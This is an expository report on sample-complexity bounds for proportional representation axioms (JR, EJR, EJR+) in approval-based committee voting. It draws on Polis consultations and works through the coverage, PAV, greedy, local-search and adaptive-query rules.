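# Proportional representation guarantees when raters are sampled and preferences are predicted

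## What a representation guarantee promises, and what sampling and prediction leave unknown

Proportional representation is the principle that a group's share of an outcome should match its share of the people concerned. It is familiar from parliamentary elections, but it applies whenever someone picks a few options on behalf of many people, such as statements to summarize a public debate or projects for a city to fund. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has produced selection rules that provably give every large enough group of like-minded people a fair share of the selected set, whatever people's preferences are. The proofs assume a complete record of everyone's preferences, which doesn't exist in most of these settings.

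On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, participants can leave most comments without a vote. They see one short comment at a time, answer agree, disagree or pass, can add comments of their own, and can leave at any point (Gelauff, *It Takes Three to Converse*, 2026). Governments and others use Polis, and in one case roughly a thousand US adults used it to help draft a foundational document for language models. In 2015, Taiwan's vTaiwan process ran a Polis discussion of UberX and app-based ride-hailing, which contributed to the regulation of Uber there (*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, 2026). *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in that discussion submitted 197 comments and that the average participant voted on 10.57 of them, or about 5%. Their votes on the other comments are unknown,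 and the data include nothing from people who never opened the page.

Polis uses votes like these to list the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. Halpern and colleagues point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the list will include only comments from the larger group's set. To address this, the makers of Polis added a procedure that clusters participants by opinion and looks for comments typical of each cluster. The procedure has produced interesting results, but nobody has proved that its output is representative.

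### Ballots, committees and quotas

Choosing comments is formally an election, so this report uses election terms. The population is everyone the selection should represent, and a voter (or rater) is one member of the population. A candidate is one option, here a comment, and m is the number of candidates. The committee is the set of selected candidates, and k is its size. Each voter's approval ballot is the set of candidates they approve, without rankings or degrees of approval.

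A quota is the share of the population that earns one seat. With k seats, the Hare quota is 1/k, so a third of the voters earn one of three seats. The Droop quota is lower and is met by any share above 1/(k+1), which is more than a quarter of the voters when there are three seats. There are still enough seats for every group that meets it, because at most k non-overlapping groups can each hold more than 1/(k+1) of the voters. The difference between the two quotas, the quota gap, is 1/(k(k+1)), or 1/12 for three seats and 1/110 for ten. The gap matters when votes come from a sample because it is the margin for error in most of the known results. Below, "quota" alone means the Hare quota.

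Suppose 300 people are to fill three seats from five candidates. Two hundred of them approve A, B and C, and the other hundred approve D and E. Plain approval voting elects the three candidates with the most approvals, so A, B and C win with 200 each, while D and E get 100 each. A third of the voters, exactly one quota, all approve D, yet no candidate they approve is elected. This profile is similar to one in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, by Aziz, Brill and colleagues, which shows that approval voting can fail in this way for every committee size of three or more.

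Approval voting also goes wrong on real votes. Halpern and colleagues pooled votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics and used approval voting to choose ten comments. About 60% of voters approved seven or more of the ten, while about a quarter approved at most one. Under a rule designed for proportionality, less than a tenth of voters approved at most one.

### Justified representation and its stronger forms

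Approval voting fails to provide justified representation (JR) here. A committee satisfies JR if, in every group that makes up at least 1/k of the population and whose members all approve some common candidate, at least one member approves someone on the committee. In the example, {A, B, C} fails JR, and any committee with at least one candidate from each side satisfies it.

JR guarantees that if a full quota of voters approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves someone on the committee. It does not guarantee this for each of them, and no rule could always do so. Aziz and colleagues give an example with nine voters, three seats and four candidates, in which every candidate has exactly three supporters, a full quota, and at least one of those three approves nobody else. Satisfying every voter in these groups would require electing all four candidates. JR does ensure that, for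 any candidate, the supporters who approve nobody on the committee number less than one quota. A committee can therefore be tested by counting each candidate's unrepresented supporters. It fails JR if any count reaches n/k, where n is the number of voters.

The committee {A, D, E} satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one member. Yet a third of the voters get two of the three seats, while the two thirds who agree on A, B and C get one. Extended justified representation (EJR) rules this out. It requires that if a group makes up at least ℓ quotas and its members all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more committee members. The 200 voters who agree on A, B and C make up two quotas, so at least one of them must approve two committee members. The committee {A, B, D} satisfies this. When voters divide neatly into parties, EJR gives each party at least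 its proportional share of seats, rounded down, if it runs enough candidates. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, give the example of a party with 31% of the voters, which should get at least three of ten seats.

Real groups are seldom so united, and EJR weakens quickly when they are not. Consider a changed profile in which 100 voters approve A and B, 100 approve A and C, and 100 still approve D and E. The committee {B, C, D} gives every voter exactly one approved member. Although 200 voters approve A, EJR does not entitle them to two seats because A is the only candidate they share. Brill and Peters (2023) proposed EJR+ to fix this in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*. Under EJR+, if at least ℓ quotas of voters approve the same candidate outside the committee, at least one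 of those voters must approve ℓ or more members. The committee {B, C, D} fails because none of the 200 voters who approve A approves two members, while {A, B, D} passes.

EJR+ implies EJR, which implies JR, and a committee that satisfies EJR+ always exists. EJR+ is also much easier to check than EJR. Checking EJR is coNP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. To check EJR+, we take each unelected candidate and each ℓ from 1 to k, count the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ committee members, and compare that count with ℓ quotas. Dong and Peters also argue that a proportional committee should remain proportional when its members gain approvals, a condition that EJR+ always meets but EJR can violate. They report that researchers use both versions, often without explaining their choice.

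### Two scores that deliver the axioms

JR and EJR are tests that a committee passes or fails. Maximising a score helps to find a committee that passes, and two scores are useful for this. Coverage is the share of voters who approve at least one committee member. The PAV score comes from proportional approval voting, a rule that the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. It is the average over voters of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j, where j is the number of members the voter approves, so each additional member a voter approves adds less to the score.

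| Committee | Coverage | PAV score | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 1.22 | fails | fails |
| A, D, E | 1.00 | 1.17 | holds | fails |
| A, B, D | 1.00 | 1.33 | holds | holds |

The table uses the original profile, with 200 voters for A, B and C and 100 for D and E.

A committee with the highest coverage satisfies JR. Suppose it left out a full quota of voters, who approve none of its members but all approve the same other candidate. The remaining voters are at most 1 − 1/k of the population, so at least one of the k members is the only approved member for less than 1/k of the population. Replacing that member with the other candidate would cover more voters, so the committee could not have had the highest coverage.

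The argument from the PAV score to EJR also uses a swap. If a voter approves j members, removing one of them lowers that voter's score by 1/j, so the voter's losses over all possible removals add up to at most 1. There is therefore some member whose removal lowers the average score by at most 1/k. Suppose ℓ quotas of voters all approved the same candidate outside the committee, and each approved fewer than ℓ members. Adding that candidate would raise each of these voters' scores by at least 1/ℓ, and the average over all voters by at least 1/k, so a swap could raise the score.

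In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation*, Aziz and Huang (2017) give the extra step needed when gain and loss are exactly equal. They also note that the argument requires only that no single swap improves the PAV score, not that the score is the maximum. This helps because finding the highest PAV score is computationally hard. Since the argument needs only one neglected candidate, Brill and Peters could reuse it to show that PAV also satisfies EJR+.

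A committee also doesn't need the best possible coverage to satisfy JR. Kehne (2026) observes in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* that coverage less than 1/k² below the best possible is enough, so a committee chosen using estimates of coverage may still satisfy JR.

### Three kinds of missing information

Everything so far assumed a full ballot from every voter. Information can go missing in three ways, and they do different kinds of damage.

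If chance alone decides who is never asked, statistics can bound the resulting harm, as the rest of this section explains. But participants in a typical online consultation are not chosen at random. As Gelauff notes, the convener decides who hears of a Polis conversation. Those who hear of it then decide whether to take part. In the largest conversation in his collection, with 33,547 participants, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen asked its early supporters what it should stand for. Even a perfectly proportional summary of those votes would represent only early supporters of Aufstehen.

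Participants do not see every statement, which is why 95% of the Taiwanese table is blank. The blanks are uneven because Polis can show the convener's own statements first or draw statements with unequal weights, and because fewer people are left to vote on a comment that arrives late. Blanks also hide which approvals belong to the same person, and counting approvals cannot recover this. In the example of 300 voters, suppose instead that the 100 supporters of D and E are half of the 200 who approve A, B and C, and that the remaining 100 voters approve nothing. Every candidate's total stays the same, but {A, B, C} now satisfies JR because the only unrepresented voters have no candidate in common. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking the same voter about both A and D. Halpern and colleagues therefore choose each new participant's questions based on earlier answers.

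Finally, a model may supply answers that no one gave. Halpern and colleagues needed full ballots for their experiments, so they filled the gaps in the Polis data by matrix factorisation. This technique describes each participant and each comment by a short list of numbers, fits those numbers to the existing votes, and uses them to compute the missing ones. They completed ballots this way only for the experiments, and warned that running a voting rule on such ballots was unlikely to give worst-case guarantees. In the original profile, D has exactly one quota of supporters, which is 100 people. If the model wrongly predicts that one of them likes A, only 99 appear unrepresented, and {A, B, C} passes the test for JR. If D had 120 supporters, the test would still detect the violation after 20 such mistakes, but not after 21. Asking more people does not fix this if the model keeps making the same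 mistake about the same sort of person.

### Holding for the sample and holding for the population

If a random sample of people each fill in a complete ballot, so that no preferences need to be predicted, a rule such as PAV is certain to satisfy EJR+ for that sample. Usually, though, the guarantee is wanted for the whole population from which the sample was drawn.

Suppose the 300 voters represent a large population with the same shares, so that a third approve D and E, and 30 people are drawn at random. The quota within the sample is ten people. If the sample contains nine or fewer supporters of D and E, as about 43% of samples do, {A, B, C} satisfies JR for the sample but fails it for the population. PAV is more robust than JR alone because it still includes D or E when the sample has eight or nine of their supporters. It switches to {A, B, C} at seven or fewer, which happens in about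 17% of samples. With 300 people in the sample, the risk that PAV chooses {A, B, C} falls to around one in a thousand.

The switch occurs because, on this profile, PAV leaves the minority without a seat only when the minority's share of the sample drops below a quarter, the Droop threshold for three seats. The true share is a third, so the guarantee fails only if the sample understates that share by more than 1/12, the quota gap.

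Kehne formalizes this by treating the population as a probability distribution over ballots, where each ballot's probability is its frequency in the population. A rule receives a fixed number of ballots drawn at random from this distribution and returns a committee. The rule satisfies an axiom for the population with probability 1 − δ if, for every possible population, the committee it returns has at least a 1 − δ chance, over the random sample, of satisfying the axiom for the whole population. The sample complexity of the axiom is the number of voters that must be sampled to achieve this.

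The probability is over the random draw. With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty repetitions of the whole exercise would end with a committee that fails the axiom. This does not mean that 95% of people, or 95% of groups, are represented, and any committee already chosen either satisfies the axiom or does not. The guarantee is also demanding because it must hold "whatever the population looks like". Thirty voters might be plenty for a population in near agreement, but nobody knows beforehand whether theirs is, and on the population above, PAV with 30 voters has a δ of at least 0.17.

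### From one candidate's support to a hundred

Nearly every result about sample size rests on two tools, and both are easiest to see on the plain task of estimating support.

Take one candidate, whom some unknown share of the population approves. Ask n randomly drawn voters and write down the share who say yes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this figure is off by ε or more, in either direction:

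probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here exp(x) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, so the bound shrinks very fast as n grows. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep the error below five percentage points with 95% probability, we set ε and δ to 0.05 and need 738 voters. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, so 738 voters are enough for a town or for the whole of Taiwan. Halving the permitted error quadruples the required sample.

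The inequality holds whatever the true share is, so it can overstate the risk. For the 300 sampled voters above, the one-sided version, exp(−2nε²) with ε = 1/12, gives 1.6%, while the true risk is about 0.1%. The inequality also requires that the draws be random and independent and that the answers be the voters' own. If the sample consists of volunteers or predicted ballots, a large n does not make the bound apply to the population.

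With 100 candidates, 738 voters are no longer enough. Each estimate may have a 5% chance of missing by five points or more, so up to five of the hundred could be expected to miss, and a selection rule may well pick a candidate because its estimate is too high. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the estimates tend to miss together. We can therefore keep the total risk to 5% by allowing each estimate a 0.05% risk. Putting δ = 0.0005 into the formula gives 1,659 voters.

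A hundred times as many candidates therefore requires only a little over twice as many voters, because the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The same 1,659 people can answer about all 100 candidates, since the union bound holds even if the errors are not independent. The 197 comments in the Taiwanese discussion would require 1,795 people.

That figure assumes that each person votes on all 197 comments. At 10.57 votes per person, collecting 1,795 answers on every comment would take about 33,500 participants, even if the platform spread the comments evenly and at random. That is almost exactly the size of the Aufstehen conversation, and the votes would still show only how much support each comment has, not how the groups supporting different comments overlap, which JR depends on.

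## How many fully surveyed voters are enough

Kehne studies the setting in which each sampled voter fills in a complete approval ballot. The sample then shows how the supporters of different candidates overlap, and only the ballots of voters outside the sample are missing. The share of sampled voters who approve at least one member of a committee estimates that committee's coverage, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to this estimate just as it does to the support of a single candidate. The simplest way to aim for JR is therefore to choose the committee with the highest coverage in the sample. Its true coverage will usually fall a little short of the best possible, so the number of voters needed depends on how large the shortfall can be before JR may fail.

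### How close to the best coverage is close enough

The swap that shows why the highest coverage secures JR also gives the tolerable shortfall, once we work out how much coverage it gains.

If a committee fails JR, some outside candidate has at least 1/k of the population as unrepresented supporters, and the committee covers at most 1 − 1/k. The groups of voters who approve just one member don't overlap, so for at least one of the k members that group's share of the population is at most

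(1/k) · (1 − 1/k) = 1/k − 1/k²

Replacing that member with the outside candidate loses at most this much coverage and gains at least 1/k, so coverage rises by at least 1/k². A committee that fails JR is therefore at least 1/k² below the maximum coverage, and any committee closer to the maximum than that satisfies JR.

The margin can't be any larger, as an example with five seats and six candidates shows. Each candidate has a separate group of supporters. One group is 20% of the population and the other five are 16% each. Only the 20% group is a full quota, so the committee that omits its candidate fails JR. That committee covers 80% of the population, while the best covers 84%. The difference is four percentage points, which is exactly 1/k² for k = 5.

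The same averaging shows that a committee with the highest coverage satisfies JR even at the Droop quota. This is a stricter requirement than JR itself, which uses the Hare quota, and the difference between the two quotas leaves room for sampling error. If the Droop version had to hold for the population, there would be no such room, and Kehne proves that no fixed number of sampled voters could then be enough.

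### From the margin to a number of voters

Suppose the sample estimates the coverage of every possible committee with an error of less than 1/(2k²). The errors for the committee with the highest coverage in the sample and for the truly best committee then add up to less than 1/k². The sample winner's true coverage is therefore less than 1/k² below the best, so it satisfies JR.

Let C be the number of ways to choose k candidates out of m. The union bound works for committees as it does for candidates, so we allow each of the C estimates a risk of δ/C. Putting that risk and an error of 1/(2k²) into the formula from Hoeffding's inequality gives

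n = ln(2C/δ) / (2 · (1/(2k²))²) = 2k⁴ · ln(2C/δ)

For 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the calculation runs as follows.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error, 1/(2k²) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Possible committees, C | 75,287,520 | about 17.3 trillion |
| ln(2C/δ) = ln(40C) | 21.826 | 34.171 |
| 2k⁴ | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| Voters needed, n | about 27,300 | about 683,400 |

Doubling the number of seats multiplies the sample by 25. A factor of 16 comes from the margin, which shrinks to a quarter and enters the formula squared. The rest comes from the number of committees, C, which grows enormously but enters only through its logarithm. Since ln C is at most k · ln m, the sample needs to be at most 2k⁴ · (k ln m + ln(2/δ)), which is of order k⁵ log m if we leave out constants and logarithms of k and 1/δ.

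Kehne's proof gives the same order with a slightly smaller constant, because an error in each estimate matters in only one direction: when it makes the best committee look too bad or a poor committee look too good. The smaller constant reduces the number of voters needed by about 3% for five seats and 2% for ten.

The other inputs matter much less than k. For five seats, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 200 raises the number of voters required from 27,300 to about 31,700. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.5% instead raises it to about 30,200.

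If the 33,547 participants in the Aufstehen conversation had been a random sample and had each voted on all of 100 comments, they would have met the bound for a committee of five but fallen far short of it for a committee of ten. In a city of 300,000 people, the bound for ten seats is larger than the whole population, so the organiser could be sure of the same guarantee only by asking everyone. The formula allows the same person to be drawn twice, but Kehne notes that drawing different people each time is at least as informative, so the bound still holds. The bound is calculated for the worst possible population and shows only that this many voters are enough, so a smaller sample might also be enough.

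### Other rules, and why they need a similar number

Finding the committee with the highest coverage can mean comparing trillions of committees. A greedy rule avoids this by filling one seat at a time, always with the candidate who has the most supporters among voters who don't yet approve any committee member.

The quota gap determines how accurate the greedy rule's estimates must be. Suppose the candidate it picks is always less than one quota gap worse than the best available. As long as some candidate has at least 1/k of the population as unrepresented supporters, each new member then adds more than 1/k − 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/(k+1) to the coverage. After k such additions, less than 1/(k+1) of the population is unrepresented, which is too few to violate JR. If at any point no candidate has that many unrepresented supporters, the committee already satisfies JR, and adding members can't undo this.

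The greedy rule makes only m comparisons per seat, which could reduce the number of voters needed if those comparisons were fixed in advance. But the comparisons for the second seat depend on who remains unrepresented after the first, and the first member was chosen based on the same ballots. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the quantity being estimated was fixed before anyone looked at the ballots, so Kehne draws a fresh sample for each seat. For five seats and the same m and δ as before, that means about 16,600 voters per seat and 83,000 in all. The organiser could also reuse one sample, but the union bound would then have to include every partial committee the rule might have built, and their number is again of order mᵏ. Both methods bring back the factor k, and the total is of order k⁵.

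PAV also needs on the order of k⁵ fully surveyed voters, and it guarantees EJR+. If a committee violates EJR+, adding some unelected candidate raises its PAV score by at least 1/k. If we add this candidate before removing anyone, there are k+1 members to choose from instead of k, and at least one of them can be removed with a loss of at most 1/(k+1). The swap gains at least 1/k − 1/(k+1), which is the quota gap, so a committee satisfies EJR+ if its PAV score is less than one quota gap below the best.

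The number of committees to compare is the same as for coverage, but the constants are worse. For five seats, the margin is 1/30 instead of 1/25. A single ballot can also add up to 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 to the score, compared with at most 1 for coverage, and the required sample grows with the square of that range. The calculation used in the table gives about 205,000 voters for five seats and 7.1 million for ten. The stronger axiom requires between seven and eleven times as many voters, even though both bounds are of order k⁵.

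The greedy justified candidate rule satisfies EJR+ without maximising a score. It works through the group sizes from ℓ = k down to ℓ = 1. At each size, it searches for a candidate with enough supporters who each have fewer than ℓ committee members they approve, adds that candidate to the committee, and repeats the search. In the sampled version, the required number of such supporters is ℓ times a threshold halfway between the Droop and Hare quotas. If the sample is large enough, the rule leaves out no group with a valid claim at the Hare quota and adds no candidate whose supporters fall short at the Droop quota.

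The second property limits the committee to k members. To show this, we track a score for each voter, starting at 0. Each time the rule adds a candidate at size ℓ, the score of every supporter with fewer than ℓ members rises by 1/ℓ. These supporters make up more than ℓ/(k+1) of the population, so each addition raises the average score by more than 1/(k+1). No voter's score exceeds 1, because a voter whose last increase was 1/ℓ has had at most ℓ increases, none larger than 1/ℓ. The rule can therefore add at most k members. Each check of the ballots either adds a member or finishes a group size, so there are at most 2k checks. With a fresh sample for each check, the total sample size is again of order k⁵.

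Local search for PAV starts from any committee and improves it one swap at a time. Kehne accepts a swap if it raises the score in the sample by at least two thirds of a quota gap. With high probability, this accepts every swap that would raise the score among all voters by a full gap, and every accepted swap raises that score by at least a third of a gap. The PAV score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, so the search ends after a number of swaps of order k². Each swap requires a fresh sample of order k⁴ voters, for a total of order k⁶.

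The sixth power comes from using fresh ballots for every step. A single sample of order k⁵ is enough, because it can accurately estimate the PAV scores of all committees at once, and those estimates remain valid whichever committees the search visits.

No comparable bound exists yet for the method of equal shares, a popular rule in participatory budgeting. The method gives every voter an equal budget, and a candidate's supporters share the price of electing that candidate. Kehne suspects that such rules are harder to run on samples, because the money left for later candidates depends on how many supporters earlier candidates had, and a sample only gives an estimate of that number.

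### A rough start followed by smaller and smaller swaps

Plain PAV needs many voters because it compares all committees at the final level of accuracy. Local search compares only about km swaps at a time, but it may need a great many swaps if it starts from a bad committee. Kehne's improvement is to run PAV on a smaller sample to find a roughly good committee, then refine it with swaps.

In the simplest version, PAV only needs to get within k^(1/3) quota gaps of the best score. Each later swap gains at least a third of a gap, so at most 3k^(1/3) single swaps can follow. The two stages then need about the same number of voters, on the order of k^(13/3), or about k^4.33.

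The convergent-search rule gets down to order k⁴ by starting with larger swaps. Consider a committee of 65,536 seats, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers round, and ignore constants and logarithms for now.

1. PAV picks a committee within √k = 256 gaps of the best score.
2. The rule exchanges 16 members at a time, as long as it finds such a swap that gains at least 16 gaps.
3. It exchanges four members at a time, for gains of at least four gaps.
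4. It exchanges two at a time, for gains of at least two.

The number of swaps stays small because each swap size is the square root of the one before. Sixteen swaps in the second step would together gain 256 gaps, the most that the starting point could have fallen short by. Four swaps of four members each in the next step would amount to one swap of at most 16 members with a gain of 16 gaps, but the second step ended because no such swap was left. The same reasoning limits the last step to two swaps.

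Errors from the early steps therefore don't add up. When a step ends, no swap of that size would gain more than the threshold in the population, and this holds for the current committee however the rule arrived at it. An unlucky early choice can make more swaps necessary, but the total never exceeds the limit. The probabilities of failure do add up across steps, so Kehne divides δ among them, which adds only logarithmic terms.

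Each step also needs about the same number of voters. There are about (mk)^s possible swaps of s members, so the union bound multiplies the required sample by s. The required gain is s times the gap, and the sample shrinks with the square of this margin, which divides it by s². Each swap therefore needs k⁴/s voters, up to logarithmic factors. A step makes at most s swaps, so it needs on the order of k⁴ voters. The number of steps grows only as log log k.

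In the real rule, a swap that seems to gain the required amount may gain only a third of it, and swap sizes must be whole numbers. Kehne accounts for both by dividing all the thresholds by 12(log₂ k)³ and letting them shrink more slowly from one step to the next. At the end, no single swap gains a full quota gap, and the committee satisfies EJR+.

These corrections require many voters because the full bound contains the ninth power of log k. With Kehne's constants, the "rough" start is looser than the final margin only if √k exceeds 12(log₂ k)³, which requires a committee of around 500 billion seats. For any realistic committee, plain PAV needs fewer voters. With 10,000 candidates, even the simpler version with single swaps needs fewer voters than plain PAV only for committees of about 750 seats or more.

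The result still matters in theory. Kehne also proves that coming within 1/k² of the best coverage requires on the order of k⁵ voters, so JR can be guaranteed with fewer voters than the near-best coverage that implies it.

### Which rules run in reasonable time

Computer scientists usually call a task tractable if an algorithm can complete it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The table omits the log m factor shared by all the bounds.

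| Rule | Axiom | Order of voters | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | JR | k⁵ | no known method |
| Greedy coverage | JR | k⁵ | yes |
| PAV | EJR+ | k⁵ | no known method |
| Greedy justified candidate rule | EJR+ | k⁵ | yes |
| Local search for PAV, fresh ballots | EJR+ | k⁶ | yes |
| Convergent search | EJR+ | k⁴ | no known method |

Maximising coverage is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best coverage. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2021) shows that even checking whether a given committee has the highest coverage is hard, and that keeping k small is unlikely to help much. JR avoids this problem because it only rules out certain improvements, which a greedy rule can find one at a time.

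The first step of convergent search is as hard to compute as PAV, and comparing swaps of many members adds to the difficulty. Whether a rule that needs fewer voters must be slower is an open question. In practice, the hardness may matter little for moderate sizes. Kehne cites experiments in which finding the PAV winners among 50 candidates took seconds with 1,000 voters, but the bounds require far more ballots than that.

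Caragiannis and Fehrs mainly study how many example elections are needed to learn an unknown voting rule. Xia (2025) asks a similar question in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, where the unknown can be an axiom. Kehne instead starts from a known axiom and asks how many voters are needed to satisfy it in one election.

### Promising representation only to larger groups

An organiser who can't survey hundreds of thousands of voters can offer a weaker guarantee. Relaxed JR with α = 0.8 protects only groups of at least 1.25 quotas, which for ten seats raises the threshold from 10% to 12.5% of the population. The Droop quota stays at about 9.1%, so the room for error grows from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

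Relaxing JR adds (1/α − 1)/k to the quota gap. As the committee size k grows, the original gap shrinks like 1/k², but the added term shrinks only like 1/k. Since the required sample grows with the inverse square of the total gap, its factor of k⁴ becomes k². Choosing the committee with the highest coverage then needs order k³ voters, because the number of possible committees still contributes a factor of k. Convergent search removes that factor as before, and Kehne obtains order k² for relaxed JR and even for relaxed EJR+.

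Relaxing the guarantee also greatly reduces the number of voters needed for small committees, without any new rule. If a group must make up a share g of the population to have a claim, then by the swap argument, the coverage of a committee that fails the relaxed guarantee is at least g − (1 − g)/k below the best possible, which is 1/k² when g = 1/k. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, choosing the committee with the highest coverage in the sample requires the following numbers of voters.

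| Promise | Five seats | Ten seats |
|---|---|---|
| JR | 27,300 (groups of 20%) | 683,400 (groups of 10%) |
| Relaxed JR, α = 0.8 | 4,400 (groups of 25%) | 48,600 (groups of 12.5%) |
| Relaxed JR, α = 0.5 | 560 (groups of 40%) | 4,700 (groups of 20%) |

The same formula also gives the smallest group size that is guaranteed representation on a fixed budget. If an organiser can afford 1,000 complete ballots on 100 candidates and there are five seats, the guarantee covers every group that agrees on a candidate and makes up at least 34.1% of the population. With ten seats, the threshold is 32.9%. Doubling the number of seats halves the quota, but with only 1,000 voters it barely lowers the threshold.

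## When each voter is asked about only a few candidates

The sample sizes above assume that every sampled voter gives an opinion on every candidate. In a Polis debate on climate law in Austria, that would have meant voting on more than 1,000 comments (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025, *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*). People leave much shorter ballots incomplete too. In New York City's 2023 primaries, a third of voters ranked at most one candidate in contests with four or more (cited in Huang, Kehne and Yang, 2026, *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data*).

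Halpern and colleagues therefore show each voter at most t candidates. Each query presents a list of up to t candidates to a randomly drawn voter and records which ones the voter approves. They also study an idealised exact query, in which the whole population answers the same list. This gives the exact share of people with each combination of approvals, such as those who approve A and C but not B. No platform can run exact queries, but they help prove impossibility results. An exact query provides all the information about a list that could be learned from any number of single voters, so a goal that requires many exact queries requires at least as many voters.

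An organiser can write all the lists of candidates before the first vote or choose each list based on earlier answers. Writing them beforehand prevents voters from influencing what others see and allows the heavy computation to happen offline, but such lists tend to miss the combinations that matter.

### Three candidates with equal support

Suppose an organiser must fill two seats from 100 candidates, only three of whom have any supporters. Half the population approves candidate 1 and nobody else. The other half approves both 2 and 3. The quota for two seats is one half, so JR requires candidate 1 and either 2 or 3. The organiser doesn't know which three candidates have supporters, or which of them shares no supporters with the other two.

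Asking each voter about only one candidate shows just that three candidates have 50% support each. As in the earlier example with A and D, these totals don't show which candidates share supporters, however many voters answer.

Let each list contain two candidates. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, only three help: 1 with 2, 1 with 3, and 2 with 3. Suppose the organiser fixes 275 pairs in advance, an eighteenth of the total, and gets exact answers to all of them. Since the three candidates could be anywhere among the hundred, the chance that the lists include a helpful pair is at most 3/18, or 1/6. Without a helpful pair, the three candidates look identical, and a rule that elects two of them includes candidate 1 with probability 2/3. By the union bound, the rule satisfies JR with probability at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

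With 200 candidates there are 19,900 pairs, so the same argument rules out success above 5/6 for 1,105 pairs, four times as many. The number of fixed lists must therefore grow at least as fast as m². Longer lists reduce the count, since a list of 20 contains 190 pairs, but they don't change the rate of growth. Halpern and colleagues also show how to lower the 5/6 to any value above zero, by giving the second half of the population more candidates in common, all of which look just like candidate 1.

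Quadratic growth would be tolerable, but with larger committees, a candidate that JR requires can be harder to identify. Suppose there are six seats and seven candidates, and the population is divided into 18 equal parts. Three parts approve only candidate 1, three approve candidate 1 and four of the other six, and twelve approve two of the other six. The approvals can be arranged so that six parts approve each candidate and two parts approve both candidates in each pair. JR requires electing candidate 1, because the three parts that approve only candidate 1 make up a full quota. But complete information about every pair can't distinguish candidate 1 from the others. The organiser needs lists that contain at least three of the seven candidates, which takes on the order of m³ fixed lists.

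### How far the m¹¹ bound reaches

Halpern and colleagues used a computer search to find profiles in which the essential candidate is even harder to identify. The hardest has 72 seats and 73 candidates who look identical in every combination of up to ten. A useful list must contain at least eleven of them, so the number of fixed lists must grow at least as fast as m¹¹. They conclude that fixed lists are impractical.

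The proof does not establish that conclusion for small committees. In the 72-seat profile, a rule with no information still elects 72 of the 73 candidates, so it includes the essential one 98.6% of the time. The proof makes failure likely by combining many copies of the profile into one larger election. Under its formula, the chance of satisfying JR drops to one half only when the committee has about 7,300 seats.

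The number of candidates also has to be large. A list of 20 drawn from 100 candidates contains about 15 of the 73 on average, so a single list usually breaks the disguise. With 1,000 candidates, the obstacle is real because the chance that a given list contains at least eleven of the 73 is about one in 70 million.

Committees with two or three seats need exactly the order of m². For five seats, the exponent is known only to be between 2 and 4. Halpern and colleagues conjecture that the exponent keeps growing with committee size, but nobody has proved it.

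### Letting earlier answers choose the next list

The adaptive algorithm avoids the search for helpful combinations by reviewing one committee at a time. It needs lists longer than the committee (t > k).

1. Start with any committee of k candidates.
2. Write lists that each contain the whole committee and t − k other candidates, until every outsider is on a list.
3. From the answers, calculate each outsider's marginal gain, which is how much the PAV score would rise if that candidate joined as an extra member.
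4. If the largest marginal gain is below 1/k, stop. Otherwise add that candidate, remove the member whose removal then costs least, and return to step 2.

Every list includes the current committee because the marginal gain from adding an outsider depends on how many current members the outsider's supporters also approve. A voter who approves the outsider and j current members contributes 1/(j + 1). With five seats, 100 candidates and lists of 20, each list has room for 15 of the 95 outsiders, so each round takes seven lists.

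In the original example of 300 voters, where 200 approve A, B and C and 100 approve D and E, suppose the algorithm starts with {A, B, C}. D's supporters are a third of the voters and approve no member of the committee, so D's marginal gain is 1/3. This is not below 1/k, so D joins. Removing A then lowers the score by 1/3 for each of the two thirds of voters who approve A, or 2/9 on average, so the swap raises the score by 1/9 overall. With the new committee {B, C, D}, the largest marginal gain is A's, at 2/9, which is below 1/k, so the algorithm stops.

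To see why it always stops, recall that the losses from all possible removals add up to at most 1. A newcomer with marginal gain g accounts for g of this, so one of the other k members can leave at a cost of at most (1 − g)/k. The swap therefore gains at least

g − (1 − g)/k = ((k + 1)g − 1)/k

which is at least 1/k² when g is at least 1/k. The highest possible PAV score is of order log k, so there are at most on the order of k² log k swaps. Each round needs about m/(t − k) lists, for a total of order mk² log k exact queries. With the numbers above, that is at most 57 swaps and about 400 lists.

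### What the stopping test proves

As with PAV, the test implies both EJR and EJR+ because if a group's claim went unmet, adding some candidate outside the committee would raise the score by at least 1/k. Halpern and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't depend on how the committee was chosen. Any committee whose largest marginal gain is below 1/k satisfies both axioms, even one picked by hand, so the test is also useful for audits. Brill and Peters also extend EJR+ to this query setting.

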